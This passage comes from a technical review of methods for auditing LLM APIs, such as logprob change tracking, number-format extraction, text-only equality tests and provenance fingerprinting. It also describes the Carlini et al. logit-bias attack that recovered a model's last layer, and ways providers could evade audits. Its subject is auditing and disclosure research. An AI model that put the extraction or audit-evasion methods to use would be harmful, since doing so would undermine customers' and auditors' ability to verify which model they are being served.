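Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues treat each logprob as a noisy measurement. Their method, Log Probability Tracking, sends one short prompt many times and requests a single token of output, along with the logprobs of the likeliest candidates. It averages each candidate's logprob over the earlier replies and over the later ones, then averages the absolute differences:

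*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens in the replies, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s averages before and after. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

A permutation test then shows whether *S* is larger than usual fluctuation would produce. It pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large as *S*. Suppose a token's logprob was −0.50, −0.52 and −0.54 in three earlier replies and −0.58, −0.60 and −0.62 in three later ones. The averages differ by 0.08. Of the 20 ways to choose three replies out of six, only the true split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With ten replies in each group and no overlap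 between the groups' values, it would be about 0.00001.

To measure how small a change the test can detect, the researchers altered five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models, deleted some of their weights or added random noise, in steps ranging from tiny to drastic. The resulting 290 variants form a benchmark called TinyChange. The researchers compared their method with repeatedly asking algebra questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, and with Model Equality Testing, which compares written replies.

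| Method | AUC | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues report that their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It also reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas the test using algebra questions required about 6% to be deleted and Model Equality Testing required 50%. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

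The overall advantage over the algebra questions is small, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the difference in cost is much clearer. The prices assume GPT-4.1's rates and, judging by the token counts, cover one sample of each prompt per hour. Since the test used ten replies from each side, an auditor on this budget would need about ten hours after a change to collect a full set. The prompt can be very short, because a 33-token prompt raised the AUC by only about one percentage point over the letter "x".

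The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers, sending requests every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. It flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A new graphics card, a new system prompt or new weights could each have shifted the outputs, and the data are not enough to identify the cause. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a minor change to the tokeniser. Full logits could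 narrow down the cause, because different kinds of update alter the output subspace differently, but these endpoints returned at most 20 logprobs.

### Reading the number format from 20 logprobs

Twenty logprobs can also reveal something about how a provider runs its model. Computers store numbers in formats that can represent only certain values. Just above 1, these values are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32, 0.001 in FP16 and 0.008 in BF16. In the two common versions of the 8-bit format FP8, they are 0.125 and 0.25 apart. If a model's logits are in BF16, they all lie on the grid of values that BF16 can represent.

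Logprobs don't lie on that grid, because softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, and the software usually computes that constant in FP32. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, search for the constant that puts the values back on a grid. Their accompanying article, *precision extraction*, gives an example in which the constant is 3.137399:

| Token | Logprob | Logprob plus the constant |
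|---|---|---|
| Line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 |
| " I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| Space | −2.828806 | 0.308594 |
| " You" | −3.793649 | −0.656250 |
| " It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 |

Apart from tiny rounding errors, every number in the last column is a BF16 value. Finding the constant is quick because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values. The method tries each possible value for the first logit, computes the constant it would imply, and checks whether that constant also puts the other 19 logprobs on the grid. It starts with the coarsest format and moves to finer ones. A BF16 value has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the coarser FP8 grid, so 20 values would all fit by luck about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If no coarser format fits, the method reports FP32.

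The researchers sent 100 prompts to each of ten commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite appeared to use FP32 logits. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions appeared to use BF16, and the results for 97% to 100% of prompts were consistent with this format. Neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed these findings.

A number format is weak evidence of a model's identity, since thousands of unrelated models use BF16. The method identifies only the format of the logits just before softmax, so a provider that compresses its weights to 8 bits but computes the logits in BF16 would still appear to use BF16. A finding of FP32 is even weaker evidence, because any FP32 adjustment to the logits, such as a penalty for repeated words, takes them off the coarser grid. In simulations, the method also misidentified one version of FP8 as the other in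 11% of cases. The format is most useful when tracked over time. If an endpoint switches from BF16 to FP32 overnight, the provider has changed something about how it serves the model.

### Tests that need only text from the endpoint

When an endpoint returns no logprobs, an auditor can compare many of its replies with replies from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. They compare the average number of matches within each set of replies with the average between the two sets:

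average within the endpoint's replies + average within the reference's replies − 2 × average between them

If pairs of replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average and mixed pairs match at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources have the same distribution of replies, the result should be close to zero. This quantity is a maximum mean discrepancy, and the auditor can get a p-value by shuffling replies between the sets.

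In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. These simulations compared tokens, but many APIs return only text. When the test compared characters instead, its power was 100% against a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but only 7% against an 8-bit version, barely above the 5% false positive rate.

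Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine providers offered for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision model and the FP16 version, so a provider could use either without being flagged. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity may not have swapped the model, however, because the endpoint's replies were less varied than the original's, which an incorrectly applied sampling setting could also cause.

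Every Together AI endpoint passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantisation, which is likely to affect the output. Only one other provider disclosed changes likely to do so. The test has low power against 8-bit models, so a pass does not show that the weights were unaltered. The paper discloses that Liang is also a co-founder of Together.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each reply by scoring it with the trusted local copy of the model. The auditor sends each prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to the local copy. The local copy ranks each token in a reply among all the candidates, and the reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The score is low if the local copy would have chosen similar words.

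The auditor then finds where the endpoint's score ranks among the 100 local scores. If it is higher than 30 of them, its position is 0.30. Over many prompts, an endpoint that runs the same model should produce positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many fall near one end, the endpoint's replies are systematically more or less surprising than the local copy's. The auditor computes a p-value for the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of whether values follow a given distribution.

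The researchers varied the share of swapped replies from 0% to 100%. Each score below is the detection rate averaged over that range, so a score near 0.05 means the test did no better than its false positive rate.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
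| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Neither test detects 8-bit versions well, and these are the substitution a provider could most easily make without customers noticing. The rank-based test was much better at detecting hidden jailbreak prompts, which are instructions that make a model ignore its safety training, with scores of 0.858 to 0.895. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) also trained classifiers to distinguish text written by 8-bit models from text written by the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

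Scoring an endpoint's replies with a local copy of the model doesn't replace the endpoint's own logprobs, because it gives only the local copy's probabilities for those words. Without the endpoint's logprobs, the auditor can estimate the served model's probabilities only by counting words over many replies, so small differences are easy to miss.

Choosing prompts carefully recovers some of this sensitivity. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the more likely token, but on these prompts tiny fluctuations change which one it chooses, so both appear over repeated queries. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so only one appears.

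This method, called B3IT, had an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange at a cost of $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.88 at a cost of $67. B3IT also identified eight lasting changes during 23 days of monitoring 53 live endpoints. Together's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a 14B model. However, B3IT compares an endpoint only with its own past, so it would not detect an endpoint that had served the wrong model from the first day.

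Customers of closed models have no local copy, but they can compare a reseller's API with the developer's official one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that involves prompting both repeatedly to pick a letter, number or colour and comparing how often each answer comes up. The problem seems to be common. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit of unofficial APIs that found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. In that audit, 45.83% of the endpoints evaluated failed a fingerprint check.

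### Honest causes of a mismatch

A provider accused of swapping a model could reply that it only changed its hardware or software, which is a serious objection because such changes can have large effects. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that logprobs differ between inference engines, the programs that run a model, even when the engines choose the same words. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to FP8 moved the logits by up to about one unit. Two ways of computing attention in BF16 produced logits that differed by 2.08 on average at the most affected token, and they chose a different top token on 8% of prompts. If these figures are comparable, an ordinary software choice can change the logits more than quantisation does.

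This matters a great deal for an accusation of fraud, but little to someone who needs reproducible results, because any lasting shift is worth knowing about. Zhu, Ye and colleagues checked part of the problem by running the same models on two types of graphics card, and their test flagged a difference in only 6% to 9% of trials. Formatting can also trigger a flag. Model Equality Testing flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial, apparently because the API dropped a space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%.

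System prompts are harder to allow for because many providers add their own. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers, and proposes instead comparing which software tools a model selects.

Another approach is to test the endpoint against a range of honest set-ups. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrates its test on 16 to 19 versions of the advertised model with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions. A local copy scores how surprising each reply is:

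*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A reply's surprise is the sum of its tokens' negative logprobs, and its score is the number of standard deviations that sum lies above the mean under the local copy. If the mean is 45 and the standard deviation is 5, a reply with a surprise of 62 scores 3.4. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the method first chooses the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. The endpoint fails only if that count is higher than almost any legitimate set-up would produce.

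On 26 ordinary endpoints, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider swapped 10% of 200 replies, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model. With the same allowance for legitimate variation, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test never detected a 10% swap. The company was testing its own method, but the result shows how much power an auditor can lose by making this allowance.

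### Providers that recognise an audit

All these tests assume the auditor gets the same service as other customers. A provider that recognised the auditor's requests could answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. Repeated requests for a single token after the letter "x" are easy to recognise. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that treating the auditor differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if anyone discovered it.

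Zhu, Ye and colleagues use prompts from real conversations to make their audit look like normal traffic, but they did not test whether a provider could still recognise it. Ordinary prompts also don't help if the provider deceives only certain users. Anthropic says that DeepSeek rerouted the requests of selected users, and an auditor outside that group would have seen nothing unusual.

A provider can also hide a swap by making it for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit model, Model Equality Testing's detection rate was no higher than its false positive rate. Sending more requests would help, but it would make the audit more expensive and perhaps easier to notice.

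Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can certify which code and weights they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the server's throughput by less than 3%. The customer would no longer have to infer the model's identity from its answers, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The provider would also have to agree to use the secure hardware.

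## What API users receive, and why most of these tests are closed to them

A customer can examine a closed model only through what its API returns. Every language model API returns text, and some add logprobs for the tokens the model generates. Some also offer logit bias, which lets a customer raise or lower the scores of particular tokens before the model selects one. An investigator would learn still more from an API that scored text supplied by the customer, because the scores would show the probability the model assigns to text it did not generate.

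### What the services offer

OpenAI's limits on logprobs depend on whether a model reasons, or works through intermediate steps, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (as of 25 November 2026), developers must leave out all logprob settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no logprobs.

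OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, sets a maximum of 20 logprobs for each generated token and warns that support differs between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the GPT-5.4 models returned the chosen token's logprob but gave an error when asked for the alternatives. OpenAI also announced that on 23 October 2026 it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers used for much of their work on OpenAI's logprobs.

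Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Google Cloud's current reference still lists them, and LangChain, a library that connects software to language models, accepts requests for 1 to 20 candidates. But the feature isn't available everywhere. A developer complained on Google's forum that a newer Google interface left out the settings (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). In an earlier thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini 1.5 user reported reaching a daily limit after three requests.

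*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists the limits of several other services. Wu and colleagues got no logprobs from DeepSeek's API when they tested TokenPrint.

| Service | Logprobs for each generated token | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20, with reasoning off | October and November 2026 |
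| Google: Gemini on Vertex AI | Up to 20 | October 2026 |
| Alibaba: some Qwen models | Up to 5 | May 2026 |
| Cloudflare: Moonshot's Kimi | Up to 20 | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None | August 2026 |
| A server running vLLM, a free program for hosting models | Any number | October 2026 |

Finlayson and colleagues write in their paper on rankings that access to token probabilities has become increasingly rare, but Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) write in *What do your logits know?* that many leading APIs show the top 20. Each description fits part of OpenAI's range, because its smaller models can return logprobs and GPT-6 Astra cannot.

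OpenAI's guide doesn't explain why the API returns no logprobs for answers produced with reasoning. Even if it did return them, an outsider would struggle to use them, because the probability of each word in the answer depends on the reasoning before it. An investigator would need that reasoning in full to compare another model's probabilities.

OpenAI once let customers score their own text by combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that repeated the prompt in the reply. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI ended that combination in 2023. Its API now scores only generated tokens, which rules out TRACE and the most direct form of the training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes the investigator has access to software such as vLLM, which can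 score any text.

The same gap affects research on other subjects. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly open-weight models favoured a given action by scoring the action's tokens. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they had to make the models choose between options instead.

### How logprobs exposed the last layer

Until early 2024, a customer could combine logprobs with logit bias to get values that an API did not normally show. Adding a large bias to an unlikely token moved it into the list of most likely tokens, for which the API returned logprobs. The customer knew the size of the bias and could subtract it. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the customer a value for every token.

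Two groups found this at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treated it as an attack, while Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in its use for auditing. Enough complete outputs reveal the model's hidden size and the subspace that its unembedding matrix spans. Carlini and colleagues got permission from OpenAI to try this on five of its models:

| Model | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
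|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The layer they recovered was the true matrix multiplied by an unknown square matrix. That is enough to copy the linear signature but not to learn the individual weights, and the method cannot recover the earlier layers.

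Finlayson and colleagues estimated how the price depended on the API's features. For a model with 100,000 tokens, a hidden size of 4,096 and an API that returned five logprobs, a complete output would take 25,000 requests, and the 4,096 outputs needed for the subspace would cost $512. OpenAI's API sometimes gave different answers to the same request, and allowing for four versions of each output raised the total to $2,724. With logit bias but no logprobs, the price was $16,384, so hiding the logprobs made the method more expensive but didn't stop it. Anyone who already had the subspace could get another complete output with about 800 requests, because a few thousand of that output's values determine the rest.

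Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several defences, such as removing logit bias, forbidding customers to use it together with logprobs, or adding noise to the results, but doesn't specify which company chose which. OpenAI's reference still lists both features, with a bias from -100 to 100. According to the reference, the API adds the bias before it samples a token, but the reference doesn't specify whether the reported logprobs include it. If they don't, a customer can no longer use the bias to get logprobs for tokens that the API would otherwise leave out.

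One defence, suggested by Carlini and colleagues, is to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. It now looks weaker than it did in 2024, because Finlayson and colleagues have since pointed out that a customer could learn the order of the model's tokens by repeatedly banning its first choice, and that full rankings reveal an approximation of the last layer. Limiting the number of banned tokens would reduce this leak. In 2023, OpenAI let customers adjust at most 300 tokens per request, and the same limit on bans would reveal only about the first 300 places in the ranking.

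### Other reasons to withhold the numbers

Complete outputs are large, and they help anyone who wants to distil the model because they contain much more information than the chosen words. Researchers have also reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's probabilities, so a company whose chatbot has a confidential system prompt has a reason to want those probabilities withheld.

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple found that logits can reveal details of an image that the question didn't ask about. They gave three image models computer-generated scenes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "is there a blue sphere?" They then trained simple classifiers to predict other properties of the scene from the logits behind the answer.

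For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier given only the top 20 values guessed the object's size correctly 67% of the time and its material 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With about 150 to 200 values, accuracy rose to 84% and 80%, close to the 89% and 84% achieved using the model's hidden states. On photographs, a classifier could barely tell from the top 20 values whether an unmentioned person was present (58% accuracy), but with several hundred values it was right 92% of the time. About 100 training examples were enough to beat chance, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000.

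A customer who supplied the picture learns nothing new from the leak. It matters when the numbers reach someone who is not supposed to see the whole input, for instance because a developer has added confidential text to it. The results suggest that a list of 20 poses a modest risk and a list of several hundred a serious one.

Providers also lose something by hiding these values. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should keep the leak as a feature, because it lets customers check which model they are getting. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of someone learning the last layer. If both are right, the restrictions prevented a fairly small loss to providers and took away outsiders' most precise test of a model's identity. Providers may have had larger losses in mind, since distillation and prompt reconstruction threaten more than one layer.

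### Which tests an ordinary account can run

| Test | What it needs from the closed model | Can an ordinary customer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights, gradients, attention patterns or hidden states | The weights | No |
| Linear signature and ellipse | More logprobs per token than the hidden size | No |
| Ranking signature | The order of hundreds or thousands of tokens | No |
| TRACE | Logprobs for supplied text | No |
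| Training-order test | Logprobs for supplied text, or rough estimates from replies | Only with estimates, and only if the training order is known |
| Number-format test | 20 logprobs for one token | On some models |
| Log Probability Tracking | Logprobs of the likeliest tokens | On some models |
| TokenPrint | The 5 to 20 likeliest tokens in order | On some models |
| Kim and Lee's likelihood gap | One logprob per generated token | On some models |
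| ZeroPrint, Model Equality Testing and B3IT | Text | Yes |

A list of 20 logprobs is too short for the geometric tests. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so some hidden state will fit almost any 20 values, whichever model produced them. Telling Olmo 3 8B from its Instruct version took 2,481 tokens, about 124 times OpenAI's maximum. API users have even less access to gradients and attention patterns. The optional extras in OpenAI's newer Responses API include search results, the output of programs the model has run, encrypted reasoning and logprobs, but nothing else from inside the model.

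The answers in the table also depend on which of the two models is closed. DistillTrace needs the teacher's probabilities, so an outsider can run it when the teacher is an open-weight model, but only the owner can when the teacher is Claude or GPT-6. Similarly, *Stemma* needs the original model's logits to create its fingerprint, but only needs the suspect model's responses to prompts.

APIs return some information about each request as well. OpenAI's replies can include a label called a system fingerprint, which customers can use to monitor changes to the company's systems. The label helps when a provider is honest about updates, but a provider that wanted to hide a change could leave the label as it was. APIs also commonly report how many tokens a text used. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) warns against treating matching counts as evidence of shared ancestry. Unrelated developers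 can adopt the same tokeniser, and their models will then split text in the same way and produce the same counts.

### Estimating probabilities by sampling

An investigator without logprobs can send one prompt many times and count the replies. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests this for closed models but notes that it gives up the efficiency of reading the probability directly. Measuring a logprob to within about 0.01 means knowing the probability to within about 1% of its value, which takes roughly

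*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × 0.01²)

samples, where *p* is the token's probability. For a probability of 0.5, *n* is 10,000. For a probability of 0.001, it is about ten million. OpenAI's API can return up to 128 replies to one request, so 10,000 samples would take only 79 requests, but the company charges for every token in every reply.

Sampling also depends on the temperature. In the three-token example, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Their order stays the same, so Wu and colleagues can use ranked lists without knowing the temperature, but someone who estimated the probabilities by counting replies would get very different figures. OpenAI doesn't let customers set the temperature when reasoning is on.

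### Testing ancestry from text alone

A test that needs only the most likely token avoids much of this expense. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the first token that two models produce after the same short random prompts. The test avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue with "be". The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the two models choose the same token. If the API samples at random, the investigator can repeat each prompt and take the most common first token.

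Unrelated models sometimes agree by coincidence, so the investigator also compares the suspect with several control models, chosen to resemble the supposed parent but unrelated to the suspect. The investigator concludes that the suspect is a derivative only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose a suspect model's output matches the supposed parent's on 420 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 350. If the two counts were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. With 42 and 35 matches out of 100 prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and the investigator would need more prompts.

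Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models. Its precision was 90–95%, so 5–10% of the pairs it flagged were not parent and child. Its recall was 80–90%, so it missed 10–20% of the true pairs. These are good results for a test that uses only text, and only a single word per prompt.

However, they are not good enough to support an accusation. If a laboratory made 20 accusations on this evidence, one or two would probably be false. The error rate would be higher if real derivatives were rarer among the suspects than in the test collections. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Chat services may also be harder to test, because they present a prompt as a user's message, and if a model opens every reply with the same polite phrase, its first word provides little evidence.

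The method also assumes that the suspect's developer has not tried to defeat it. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the output distribution or extensive retraining could weaken the signal. Shared training data can produce a false match, as it can with TokenPrint. Wu and colleagues recommend also checking the weights when they are available.

### Who can obtain more

Whoever runs the server can record far more than a customer sees. A company that hosts an open-weight model has its weights and can compute every value used in this field, from logprobs to gradients. These hosts also tend to give their customers more data. Most of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored through their logprobs were not OpenAI's, and LangChain's settings for Together AI and Fireworks both include top logprobs.

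Extra access to a closed model requires the owner's consent or legal compulsion. OpenAI approved Carlini and colleagues' experiment in advance and checked the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. An auditor could negotiate similar terms and ask for full logprobs on a fixed set of prompts. That would be enough to check the linear signature, and the owner would not have to offer full logprobs to every customer.

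A court could order both sides in a lawsuit to give an independent expert access to their models, and a regulator could do the same where the law allows. AWM takes under 30 seconds, so the expert could run it on the owner's premises and take away only the score. This would be far more informative than months of API queries if the charge was copying weights. If the charge was distillation, the expert would learn more from training data and logs.

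### What providers could disclose

Kim and Lee make the least demanding proposal, which is that APIs return one logprob for each generated token so that outsiders can screen for descendants of a known model. This looks technically easy, since the GPT-5.4 models were already returning this when the user on OpenAI's forum reported the missing alternatives. It should also leak little about the input, because even the top two logits in the Apple experiments contained hardly any information about the scene.

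The main risk of returning logprobs is that customers can combine them with logit bias. Carlini and colleagues showed that a customer could recover complete outputs, though less accurately, from an API that returned a single logprob and allowed only two values of bias. A provider could prevent this by reporting the logprob computed before any bias is applied. The benefit is also limited, because the logprobs support only screening. Returning them is still the proposal with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, especially for models that now return none.

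Finlayson and colleagues suggest giving users top-*k* rankings with *k* equal to the hidden size, which would make the precise signature available while protecting the last layer. The protection held for both Olmo 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The provider would have to reveal the model's hidden size, which is a small concession.

The length of the lists is a bigger problem. For Olmo 3 8B, each list would have 4,096 entries. Identifying one of 100,352 tokens takes 17 bits, so the ranking would add about 9 kilobytes to every generated token and more than 4 megabytes to a 500-token answer. A provider could reasonably offer this on request, but not with every reply. The rankings might also expose the model's input. Finlayson and colleagues showed only that they protect the model's parameters, and in the Apple results, a few hundred logits were enough to reveal most of what the hidden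 states contained about a picture. Rankings carry less information than logits, but nobody has measured how much of the input a ranking of 4,096 tokens would reveal.

Rankings would be most useful from hosts of open-weight models. The last layer of such a model is already public, so the host has no parameters to protect, and any customer can check a ranking against the published matrix. Customers of a closed model have no such matrix, so rankings would help mainly if someone posted a file of supposedly leaked weights.

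The proposal to deposit each model's ellipse with a trusted third party is meant for disputes over who produced an answer. It keeps the ellipse secret from the public, but the third party can check an answer only if somebody recorded thousands of logprobs for it at the time. A customer who received only text has nothing to submit, so the provider would have to return the logprobs with each answer or store them itself. If the provider stored them, the party denying responsibility would hold the evidence. The provider would also have to deposit a new ellipse after every update that changed the last layer, and a leak from the third party would let an outsider forge outputs for every model whose ellipse leaked. A court might accept these drawbacks for a few high-risk services. The deposit would add little to questions of ancestry, which a signature can't settle.

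## How much a match proves

An investigator who gets a high score, whether from downloaded weights or an ordinary API account, still has to decide how far to trust it. Most papers test a new method on models its inventors chose, so their results are hard to compare. *SoK* ran eight methods on a single benchmark, LeaFBench, and Shao and colleagues later added ZeroPrint.

### Nine tests on the same models

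LeaFBench contains 149 model instances descended from seven base models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B, TinyLlama 1.1B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Of these, 65 have their own weights, including base models, instruction-tuned versions, and fine-tuned, quantised, merged or distilled derivatives. The other 84 reuse the instruction-tuned models with different system prompts, sampling settings or retrieved documents, or with simple disguises such as noise in the outputs.

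LeaFBench counts a suspect model as a derivative if it inherited a substantial part of the source model's parameters. It therefore labels a distilled student as a descendant of the base model the student started from, so its results don't show whether a test can identify the teacher.

| Test | What it examines | AUC | Derivatives found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (the Pangu statistic) | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
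| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Hidden states | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| TensorGuard (adapted) | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Average sentence embedding | Text | 0.581 | 28.2% |

LLMmap uses a neural network to recognise models by their replies to a few probing questions. The sentence-embedding test, a simple baseline from *SoK*, averages numerical representations of the replies' meanings.

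*SoK* suggests that the first four tests fall in this order because separate training runs produce very different weights, whereas the same inputs may produce similar activations or gradients in unrelated models. Among the text tests, the order depends on the measure. TRAP has a higher AUC than Model Equality Testing but finds fewer derivatives when false accusations must be rare. ZeroPrint leads narrowly on both measures. When Shao and colleagues reran Model Equality Testing with at most 200 queries per model, it found 32.9% of derivatives. Shuo Shao led both studies, so a comparison by another team would be useful.

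LeaFBench is easier than a real theft case, because more than half of the suspects run unmodified instruction-tuned weights. Those 84 instances share only seven sets of weights, so a test that compares weights has just seven distinct cases among them. Both weight tests still did well on real derivatives. The lowest AUC for any kind of modification was 0.984 for HuRef and 0.981 for the standard-deviation test, both on fine-tuned models.

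The text tests did much worse when fine-tuning had changed the weights than when only a role-playing prompt had changed. The AUC fell from 0.719 to 0.505 for Model Equality Testing, from 0.677 to 0.535 for LLMmap, and from 0.762 to 0.619 for TRAP. On fine-tuned models, the first two were hardly better than guessing. Model Equality Testing was meant to check whether an endpoint serves one exact model, so its failure there is expected.

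These tests also worked better when the source was an instruction-tuned model. For Qwen2.5 14B, TRAP's AUC was 0.889 with the instruction-tuned version as the source and 0.504 with the base model. *SoK* attributes this to base models giving more random replies. The benchmark's make-up may matter as much, since 12 of the roughly 20 suspects in each lineage are the instruction-tuned model itself under different settings.

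The standard-deviation test's top score on LeaFBench does not settle the Pangu dispute. The benchmark has no two unrelated base models with the same architecture, which would be the hardest pair for the test to tell apart. The score may not carry over to other kinds of model either, since Huang and colleagues found white-box tests built for text models had limited success with models that also handle images.

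### What a flag is worth

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models, of which 100 are derivatives, with each test set to a 1% false positive rate. REEF would flag about 63 of the derivatives and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models, so only 39% of its 162 flags would be right. ZeroPrint would flag 37 derivatives and 99 unrelated models, so 27% of its 136 flags would be right.

Even if a test found all 100 derivatives, only about half of its flags would be right, because it would also flag 99 unrelated models. Lowering the false positive rate therefore helps much more than finding more derivatives. 86% of REEF's flags would be right if it found the same share of derivatives at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

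The auditor's reason for choosing a suspect also affects how much a match proves. If half of the suspects were derivatives, 98% of REEF's flags would be right. An auditor who tests one model because its code carries another company's copyright notice is much more likely to be testing a derivative than one who scans a whole repository. At a 1% false positive rate, a scan of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face could wrongly flag nearly 29,000 of them.

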